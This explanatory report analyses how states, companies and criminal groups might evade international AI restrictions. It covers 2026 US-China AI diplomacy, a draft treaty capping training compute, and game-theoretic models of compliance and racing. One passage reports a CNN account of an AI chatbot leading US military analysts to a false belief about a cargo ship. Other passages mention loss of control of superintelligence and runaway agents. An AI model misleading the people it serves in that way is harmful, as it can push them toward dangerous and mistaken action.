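# States, rogue actors and the evasion of international AI restrictions

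## AI restrictions and the actors who might break them

International restrictions on artificial intelligence are government limits on who may develop, obtain or use advanced AI. Some already exist. The United States, for example, controls which advanced AI chips its companies may sell to China. Others are only proposals, and the most far-reaching would forbid large-scale training everywhere, possibly for decades. Any such rule holds back those who obey it, which gives others a chance to gain ground, so the case for a restriction depends partly on who would evade it and how far they would get. Those who might evade it include great powers that cheat in secret, states that never join, companies, and criminal or terrorist groups.

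The US government has publicly emphasized the threat from private groups. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" for AI, chiefly to keep the models away from "non-state actors", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC*. On this view, the two leading AI powers work together against a danger from third parties.

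Semafor collected US senators' reactions to the planned talks with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them but wanted details first. States are also a concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty that would halt the advance of AI. The paper gives two examples of actors who could defeat the treaty: countries outside it, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have signed.

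What a restriction has to include depends partly on whether the evaders who matter are states or non-state actors. Police can raid a private group and chip suppliers can cut it off, but a government commands its own police and can use secrecy laws to hide a project.

### Compute, models and superintelligence

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic to set its parameters, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because it is a total rather than a speed, a few chips running for years can reach the same training compute as many chips running for a week.

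Analysts usually measure computing speed against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. They convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with twice the H100's computing capacity counts as two. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI training, and a well-run project might get half of that in practice. At 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them 12 days.

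A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025 and is far behind it now. It is also an open-weight model, which means its developer published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse them.

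Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration, however, has adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the US and China is about AI in general.

### What a government can restrict

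Chips are the easiest to restrict because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. The United States requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. As of November 2026, the most capable chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Renting lets a customer train a model on chips that never enter the customer's country.

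Governments can also restrict access to finished models or their release. The nearest example so far is a company's decision rather than a law. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos, according to Semafor, which cited The New York Times. Bessent's protocol would also be this kind of restriction, since its stated purpose was to keep existing models out of the wrong hands. A ban on publishing a model's parameters would be stricter.

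Limits on training apply before a dangerous model exists. The simplest is a ceiling on training compute, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The fourth target is research. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a ceiling on compute alone becomes less effective each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some research into AI algorithms. They cite the US government's existing restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent.

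Controls on chips and on access deny advanced AI to some people but not others, so whoever evades them is an outsider who usually starts with fewer resources. A ceiling on training or a ban on research also applies to the leaders, and a leader who cheats already has the chips, the engineers and the best current models. Much of the disagreement about which evaders matter seems to come from people having different restrictions in mind. Bessent was talking about access to models, while Scher and colleagues were talking about stopping the most capable states from advancing further.

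### A strict proposal: the Scher draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They published their draft in November 2025. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

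The draft centers on two thresholds for training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. The ceiling is deliberately low by industry standards because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the draft would have banned the training of both.

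To make the ceiling enforceable, the parties would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and concentrate them in facilities where inspectors have physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e outside such a facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect small laboratories and hobbyists. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The limit therefore fits the thresholds fairly well, since a hidden cluster of that size could carry out an unapproved medium-sized run quickly but a forbidden one only very slowly.

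That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a research group's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If the trend continued, in a little over four years a developer could use an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP to achieve what takes 10^24 today. Eventually consumer computers would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The same group estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The parties would have time to lower the thresholds in response to a steady trend but might get no warning of a jump.

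This is the reason for the limits on research, which are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept. Its authors call such limits "normally a bad idea". The ban would cover only work that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification (the parties' checks on one another), and would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Enforcement looks more feasible than it first sounds, because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

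The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first Executive Council, with room for other powers later. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where that fails, by imposing sanctions. They insist on global coverage because competitors are close behind. In 2025, they estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that how much longer the same actor would need to reach superintelligence is unknown, so the couple of years is better read as a lower bound on how long a two-country pause would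 provide safety.

Two objections concern evasion. The first is about breakout time, which is how long a state that openly abandons the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Because the draft lets existing chips keep running under supervision, a state could seize the chips on its territory and start training almost at once. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce. The second objection is that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs, for instance because models improve by doing more computation when they answer. Scher and colleagues concede that this is a real weakness that worsens with delay. Their claim that the scheme would be technically sufficient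 applied to the technology of late 2025. At a threefold gain per year, the same ceiling already permits noticeably better models.

### Parties, violators and outsiders

The draft relies on different measures against different actors. The table gives the terms and, for each case, the measures Scher and colleagues would mainly use.

| Actor | Meaning | Main measures in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Complying party | A state that has joined and keeps the rules | Reassurance that the others comply too |
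| Covert violator | A party that breaks the agreement in secret while claiming to comply | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence |
| Open violator | A party that leaves the agreement or breaks it without hiding the fact | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Holdout state | A state that never joined | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then pressure as above |
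| Non-state actor | A company, criminal or terrorist group, or individual not under a government's direction | National laws and police, the limit of 16 H100e |

The table includes the complying party because suspicion alone can wreck an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also expect leaders to weigh the risk that someone else's secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A state that did not want to cheat could therefore leave because it was not convinced that its rivals were complying, even if they were.

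The categories are hard to separate in practice. A covert violator that gets caught and carries on becomes an open one. A company that trains a forbidden model against its government's wishes is a non-state actor, but if officials quietly encourage it or choose not to investigate, the violation is really the state's. Outsiders could struggle to tell these two cases apart for a long time.

Some writers use "rogue actor" for terrorists, criminals or reckless companies, and others use it for governments that stay outside the rules or break them. Scher and colleagues write of coalition members responding to a "rogue actor" working towards superintelligence, which could be anyone, and a few pages later of stopping "rogue states". In practice, a terrorist group with a few dozen chips has little in common with a nuclear-armed government that has a few hundred thousand, except that both disregard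 the same rule.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The agreements Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 are far more modest than the Scher draft. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important in themselves.

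Like a Cold War hotline, the channel exists to prevent accidents from escalating. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan connected its timing to a CNN report from the week before the summit. According to CNN, an AI chatbot had led US military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear-related parts to Iran, and US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the claim. Wang inferred the connection from the dates, and neither government has linked the two events.

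Bessent also named runaway AI agents as a shared concern before the summit, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The two sides had not settled what would oblige either of them to use the channel. Wang described a disagreement over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, with China opposed to any threshold set by one side alone. In mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

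Some people on the Chinese side wanted the November round to settle these points. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the hopes of Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, which cited someone involved in the negotiations. It hoped for a common scale for grading AI risks, a wider role for other countries, and rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. A reporting rule with consequences would have been the arrangement's first obligation that a party could clearly violate.

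Bessent's own agenda was softer. In a speech on 10 November, he discussed sharing good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent publicised an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, carried by AsiaOne, mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no progress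 on alerts. Five days after the meeting, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still urging the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen understanding limits what either country may train. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow AI development. The dialogue did not cover chip controls either. According to Huxiu, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said before the September summit that they were not on the agenda. Washington tightened the controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

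The staged version of Scher and colleagues' proposal starts slowly, with confidence-building and transparency measures, and a working incident channel could count as one. But the United States and China have no agreed ceiling on frontier development, so neither can yet secretly violate one. Evidence about how they would behave under a ceiling has to come from other cases, chiefly the American chip controls, which smugglers have been trying to evade since 2022, and the older bans on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

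## How evasion changes what a restriction is worth

A government weighing a cap on AI training must consider four outcomes: both it and its rival comply, both cheat, only it cheats, or only its rival cheats. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, analysts assign a number to how much each state values each outcome, then work out what the states would do. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows which beliefs an argument depends on.

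### One game, two answers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two equal countries pursuing AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Under a restriction, the baseline pace corresponds to complying and the accelerated pace to evading.

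Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Evading against a compliant rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Since winning is worth 8 more than losing, the gain is 2, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) in general. The result depends on whether this gain is larger or smaller than c. In the first table, c is 1. Each cell gives the state's payoff first and the rival's second.

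| Cost c = 1 | Rival complies | Rival evades |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State evades | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by evading, whether its rival complies (7 against 6) or evades (5 against 3). Both therefore evade and get 5, although each would get 6 if both complied. Promises to comply are useless because each state would evade even if it were certain that the other would comply.

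In the second table c is 4 and everything else stays the same.

| Cost c = 4 | Rival complies | Rival evades |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| State evades | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each state does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is complying or evading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, though everyone prefers the stag. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) applies the parable to the United States and China. A state that cheats in this second game does so because it fears its rival will cheat, even though it would prefer that both comply.

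Which of the two games a state is playing therefore depends on how much danger it believes it brings on itself by racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses that belief as a probability. It replies to two sceptics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control over superintelligence would be very unstable because breakout is too easy. Hunter Ash argued that a country which secretly builds a controllable superintelligence wins, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

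In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it loses control with probability q, which is a disaster for everyone with a loss of size D. Otherwise it wins a prize worth W. Building against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q must be below W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is right only for someone who thinks extinction is just as bad as victory is good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

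Nobody can measure W or D, though, and governments may disagree about them. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold. Two rivals could also be in different games if they estimate the risk differently. At a ratio of 9 to 1, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 20% would keep a mutual agreement, while one that puts it at 5% would break it.

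### How confident a state has to be

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The RAND payoffs make it possible to calculate how confident each side must be. If the rival evades, the state incurs c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate and take the gain. If the rival complies, the state incurs c only if it evades. Complying is therefore the better choice when the state's confidence that its rival will comply is above the gain divided by c. In the second table that threshold is 2/4, or 50%, and if c were 20 it would be 10%. In the first table it is 200%, so no inspection system could provide enough confidence to make complying the better choice.

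Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning to argue that verification can be far from perfect and still be sufficient. They call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and give an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two values, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a state should comply if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint, and would rise to 50% if restraint were worth 3 instead of 10. Their conclusion therefore holds for a government that already thinks a race would be a disaster for itself, but is much weaker for one that is only somewhat worried.

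Ash's fear of losing matters here too. In the forum essay's model, the worse it is to lose, the more confident a state must be that its rival will comply, though this doesn't change which game the states are playing. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should comply when it is at least 44% sure its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 62% sure. This strengthens the case for good verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

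Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats in one round faces a rival that races in later ones. This can work only if the rival notices the cheating, and it works less well as AGI gets closer. In the simplest version, where each country keeps to one pace throughout, the temptation to evade is weighted by the odds that AGI arrives in the current round. Relative to the benefits of cooperating until AGI arrives, that weight is one ninth if the chance is 10% and one if it is 50%. A rule that holds easily while the forbidden capability is far off could therefore fail when it is near, even if no one's view of the risks has changed.

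### Leaders, laggards and close races

So far the two states have been equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead. Each can race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause. A pausing state can still win in their model, because it continues slowly and with maximum safety. They express the cost of catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Depending on C and the size of the lead, four things can happen:

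- both states pause whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony");
- both race ("Preemption");
- both pause if they trust each other and race if they don't ("Trust");
- the leader pauses while the laggard races ("Subversion").

Subversion is the case closest to secret cheating. In a winner-takes-all contest where the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), the published formulas make a mutual pause between evenly matched states stable once C is above roughly 1.6. If one state instead has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning at equal pace, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The laggard therefore prefers to comply only once C reaches about 3.6, whereas the leader will pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.35. When C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the laggard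 cheats and the leader cannot credibly threaten to race in response, because both know it would rather pause.

This fits with an argument Goldstein and Salib (2025) made after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably race, but two runners who start level should call it off. Some might reply that leads in AI compound, so that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib argue that even then, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and the opponent can match them. They grant that each country would worry about the other racing in secret.

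A close race is a good reason to make an agreement, but it is dangerous if there is no agreement or if the agreement collapses. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus "enmity", a number for how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

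Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's capability advantage. This is worthwhile for the runner-up whenever the leader's safety level exceeds the leader's capability advantage divided by enmity, so the leader cuts its safety to exactly that level. With an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity of 1, the leader wins with an AI that has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

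Extra teams can make this worse because the runner-up is likely to be closer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from a third to a sixth and, at full enmity, raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues add that the effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill. A two-power deal that leaves several holdout states close behind would have this problem.

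*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information about capabilities also raises the risk. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if both know everything. A runner-up that can see a narrow gap knows exactly how much safety to cut to win the race, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut would be enough.

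This is compatible with the case for verification. A party to an agreement needs to know whether its rival is complying, but it is safer if it doesn't learn how far the rival would be from winning a race. Inspectors could in principle report that a state's training runs are below the ceiling without revealing what they learn about its algorithms. Drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's research into why arms control is rare, Katzke and Futerman make the related point that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that weaken the state under inspection. Inspectors probably couldn't keep the two kinds of information completely separate, so if an agreement broke down after years of inspections, the two sides might start racing with a better idea of how close they were.

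### When a leaky restriction is still worth having

None of these models gives the overall risk to the world when a restriction is in place and someone may evade it. A simple calculation can illustrate that. Let r0 be the chance of catastrophe without the restriction, r1 the chance with it if nobody evades, and r2 the chance if an evader succeeds, meaning that it reaches the forbidden capability and doesn't merely smuggle some chips. Let e be the chance that an evader succeeds. Total risk under the restriction is then (1 − e)r1 + e·r2, and this is lower than r0 when

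e < (r0 − r1) / (r2 − r1).

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% without a restriction, 5% with perfect compliance and 35% after a successful evasion. The restriction reduces risk as long as the chance of successful evasion, e, is below 15/30, or 50%. If a successful evasion raises the risk to 65% instead, the break-even point falls to 15/60, or 25%. If the risk after a successful evasion is no higher than the risk without a restriction, the restriction can't raise the risk, however often people evade it. The formula shows that how an evader would behave after succeeding matters about as much as how likely it is to succeed.

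The value of e combines different actors' chances of success. If states have a 20% chance and non-state actors a 2% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or 21.6%. Total risk is then about 11.5% with the lower value of r2. With the higher value it is 18%, which is hardly better than having no restriction.

Most of the remaining danger in this example comes from states. Stopping every non-state actor would reduce the total risk from 11.5% to 11%, while halving the chance that a state succeeds would reduce it to 8.5%. States would still add more risk even if a terrorist group would do something much worse with the technology. If success by a non-state actor made catastrophe certain, a 2% chance of it would add 1.9 percentage points to the risk, compared with 6 from states. This conclusion depends on the assumed chances of success, 20%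 for states and 2% for non-state actors, which depend on who has the chips and engineers to build a forbidden model.

Duration also matters, especially for a restriction meant to last decades, like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A 2% chance of successful evasion each year adds up to a 33% chance over 20 years. That is within the 50% limit in the milder case, but it passes the 25% limit in the harsher one during the fifteenth year. Unless the time is used to make superintelligence safer to build or evasion harder, the growing chance of evasion eventually outweighs the restriction's benefit.

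### Why a state might refuse a deal that makes the world safer

A government cares about its own survival as well as the risk to the world. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and a state that puts its own survival first treats these as equally bad. The United States therefore sees a 10% chance of the worst outcome if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance if it holds back, so it builds.

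The comparison is different for humanity as a whole. If Chinese developers were also 10% likely to lose control, American restraint would lower the chance of a global disaster from 10% to 2%. Restraint would be better for the world unless Chinese developers were more than 50% likely to lose control. A state overtaken by a careful rival loses almost everything, but the world loses much less, so a state can reasonably refuse a bargain that makes everyone else safer.

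A ceiling that froze the United States and China where they stand would make the American lead permanent. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown on those terms, and thinks Washington would have to threaten to cut off trade to get a mutual deal. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A lagging country that signs such a deal under pressure is the kind of party that Roussel and colleagues' model would predict to cheat.

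Treating each state as one rational player also leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US administration faces an election every four years, which can push it towards decisions that a country planning decades ahead would avoid. An administration could value being ahead by the next election much more than the country values being ahead in 2040.

### One success or many small ones

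The break-even formula treats evasion as a single event. This suits superintelligence, where one project losing control could cause a catastrophe, but not harms that build up from the actions of many people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several such cases in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some technologies would devastate civilisation unless humanity became much better at preventing misuse and cooperating globally. The first two columns below follow his typology, and the other two apply it to AI.

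| Type | What goes wrong | Possible AI case | Evaders who matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident | Developers lose control of a superintelligence | Anyone able to build it |
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-intentioned people can cause it | AI helps a small group make a pandemic pathogen | Any group with access to the model |
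| Type-2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to | AI makes a disarming first strike possible | Great powers |
| Type-2b | Very many actors each do slight damage, which adds up | AI makes cyberattacks cheap for criminals | The mass of ordinary users |

Cyberattacks fit Bostrom's account only loosely, because he had in mind people following ordinary incentives, as with carbon emissions, while cybercriminals intend to do harm. But the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would each use a restricted model to do $10 million of damage a year, or $10 billion in total. If 100 of them evade the rule, it still prevents $9 billion of damage. Evasion reduces the rule's benefit in proportion, but can't make it worse than having no rule unless the rule also takes useful tools away from people who defend computer systems.

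For superintelligence, stopping nine projects out of ten might achieve little. If the tenth is the most capable and is sure to succeed eventually, the restriction only delays the outcome. The pandemic case combines the worst features of the others, because one success is enough and many people might attempt it. If 100 groups each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Cutting the number of groups to ten lowers it to about 10%, which is a big improvement but still far too high for a pandemic.

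States may also find it easier to cooperate on cumulative harms, because neither side has to give up a chance of victory. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game between states to include accumulating risks such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation. Bessent's protocol against non-state actors is an example. It could be worthwhile against cybercrime even with many leaks, but it would do nothing about a race between the two governments.

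### Would restraint put the less careful in the lead?

The most common objection to restrictions is that responsible developers will obey them and reckless ones won't. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In the break-even formula, the objection is that r2 is much higher than r0, because whoever reaches superintelligence by evading the rules will be less careful than the developers who would otherwise have reached it first.

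The actors that evade a restriction will tend to be those least worried about the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a disaster has a strong motive to comply, while one that thinks the chance is 2% has a much weaker motive. The least worried actor's project is probably also the one that spends the least on safety, and secrecy could make matters worse by cutting its engineers off from outside experts.

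Katzke and Futerman reply by considering what would happen without the restriction. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished, or to steal its results. Leaks from the project would help China catch up, but security tight enough to prevent them would make an attack more likely. They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to realise what was at stake, in which case there would be no race. The United States could keep its progress secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China could believe it was likely to win, which would mean a race so close that the United States had no time left for safety.

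That last point is the strongest part of the reply, because the objection compares a reckless evader with a careful leader, and the leader in a race doesn't stay careful. Competition pushes it to move money and researchers from control to capabilities, just as the runner-up pushes the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The risk without a restriction, r0, is therefore the risk from a hurried project, and it may not be much lower than r2. Katzke and Futerman add that even a superintelligence under full control could concentrate so much power in a few hands that American democracy would not survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their work, argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

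Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. In any stag hunt, the first claim depends on the second, because restraint is rational for a state only if it can know that its rival is restrained too.

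These replies work better for a mutual restriction than for a unilateral one. The think tank objected to the United States stopping alone, and Katzke and Futerman don't show that this would be safe. They also assume that governments are rational and well informed about the dangers, in which case they think enforcement would rarely be necessary because the prospect of conflict would deter states from evading the restriction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits differing perceptions of the risk, and such differences would produce a careless evader. A government that believes it can control superintelligence is in a prisoner's dilemma and has reason to evade the restriction, even if all the others are in a stag hunt and would comply as long as everyone else did.

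Some people conclude that the United States and China should pursue more modest measures. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in working with China to make AI safer, even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. Roussel and colleagues also suggest a middle option for future models, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety, though they expect this to be rational only in a narrow range of circumstances. Cheating on measures like these would gain little, but the measures also leave most of r0 in place.

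For a ceiling strict enough to matter, the objection is most serious when a government or company that sees no danger in superintelligence could also build it soon. An evader that would need fifteen years hardly affects whether the restriction is worth adopting, but one that could do it in two years, with chips it already owns, might mean that it isn't.

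## What it takes to build a frontier model, and who has it

The break-even example assumed that states had a 20% chance of evading a restriction and non-state actors a 2% chance. The real chances depend on who can obtain the chips, electricity, money, skilled researchers, algorithms and data that a frontier model needs. Most actors would run short of chips first.

### Chips

Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the 8-bit format but half as fast. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. At an assumed 40% of that 16-bit speed, each chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days.

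Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a supervised facility under the draft treaty, would need about 500 years for the same run. They would need about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP. (The earlier figure of two years assumed 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed, which a small hidden project would be lucky to achieve.)

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's hardware, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to running 145,000 H100s for 100 days on the same assumptions. Developers disclose little about their newer models, but Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger than Grok 4's.

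A developer also needs chips for the work that comes before the final run. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the developer never releases. Someone copying a known method could skip part of this work, but a project trying to go beyond the frontier could not, so it would need more than 29,000 chips.

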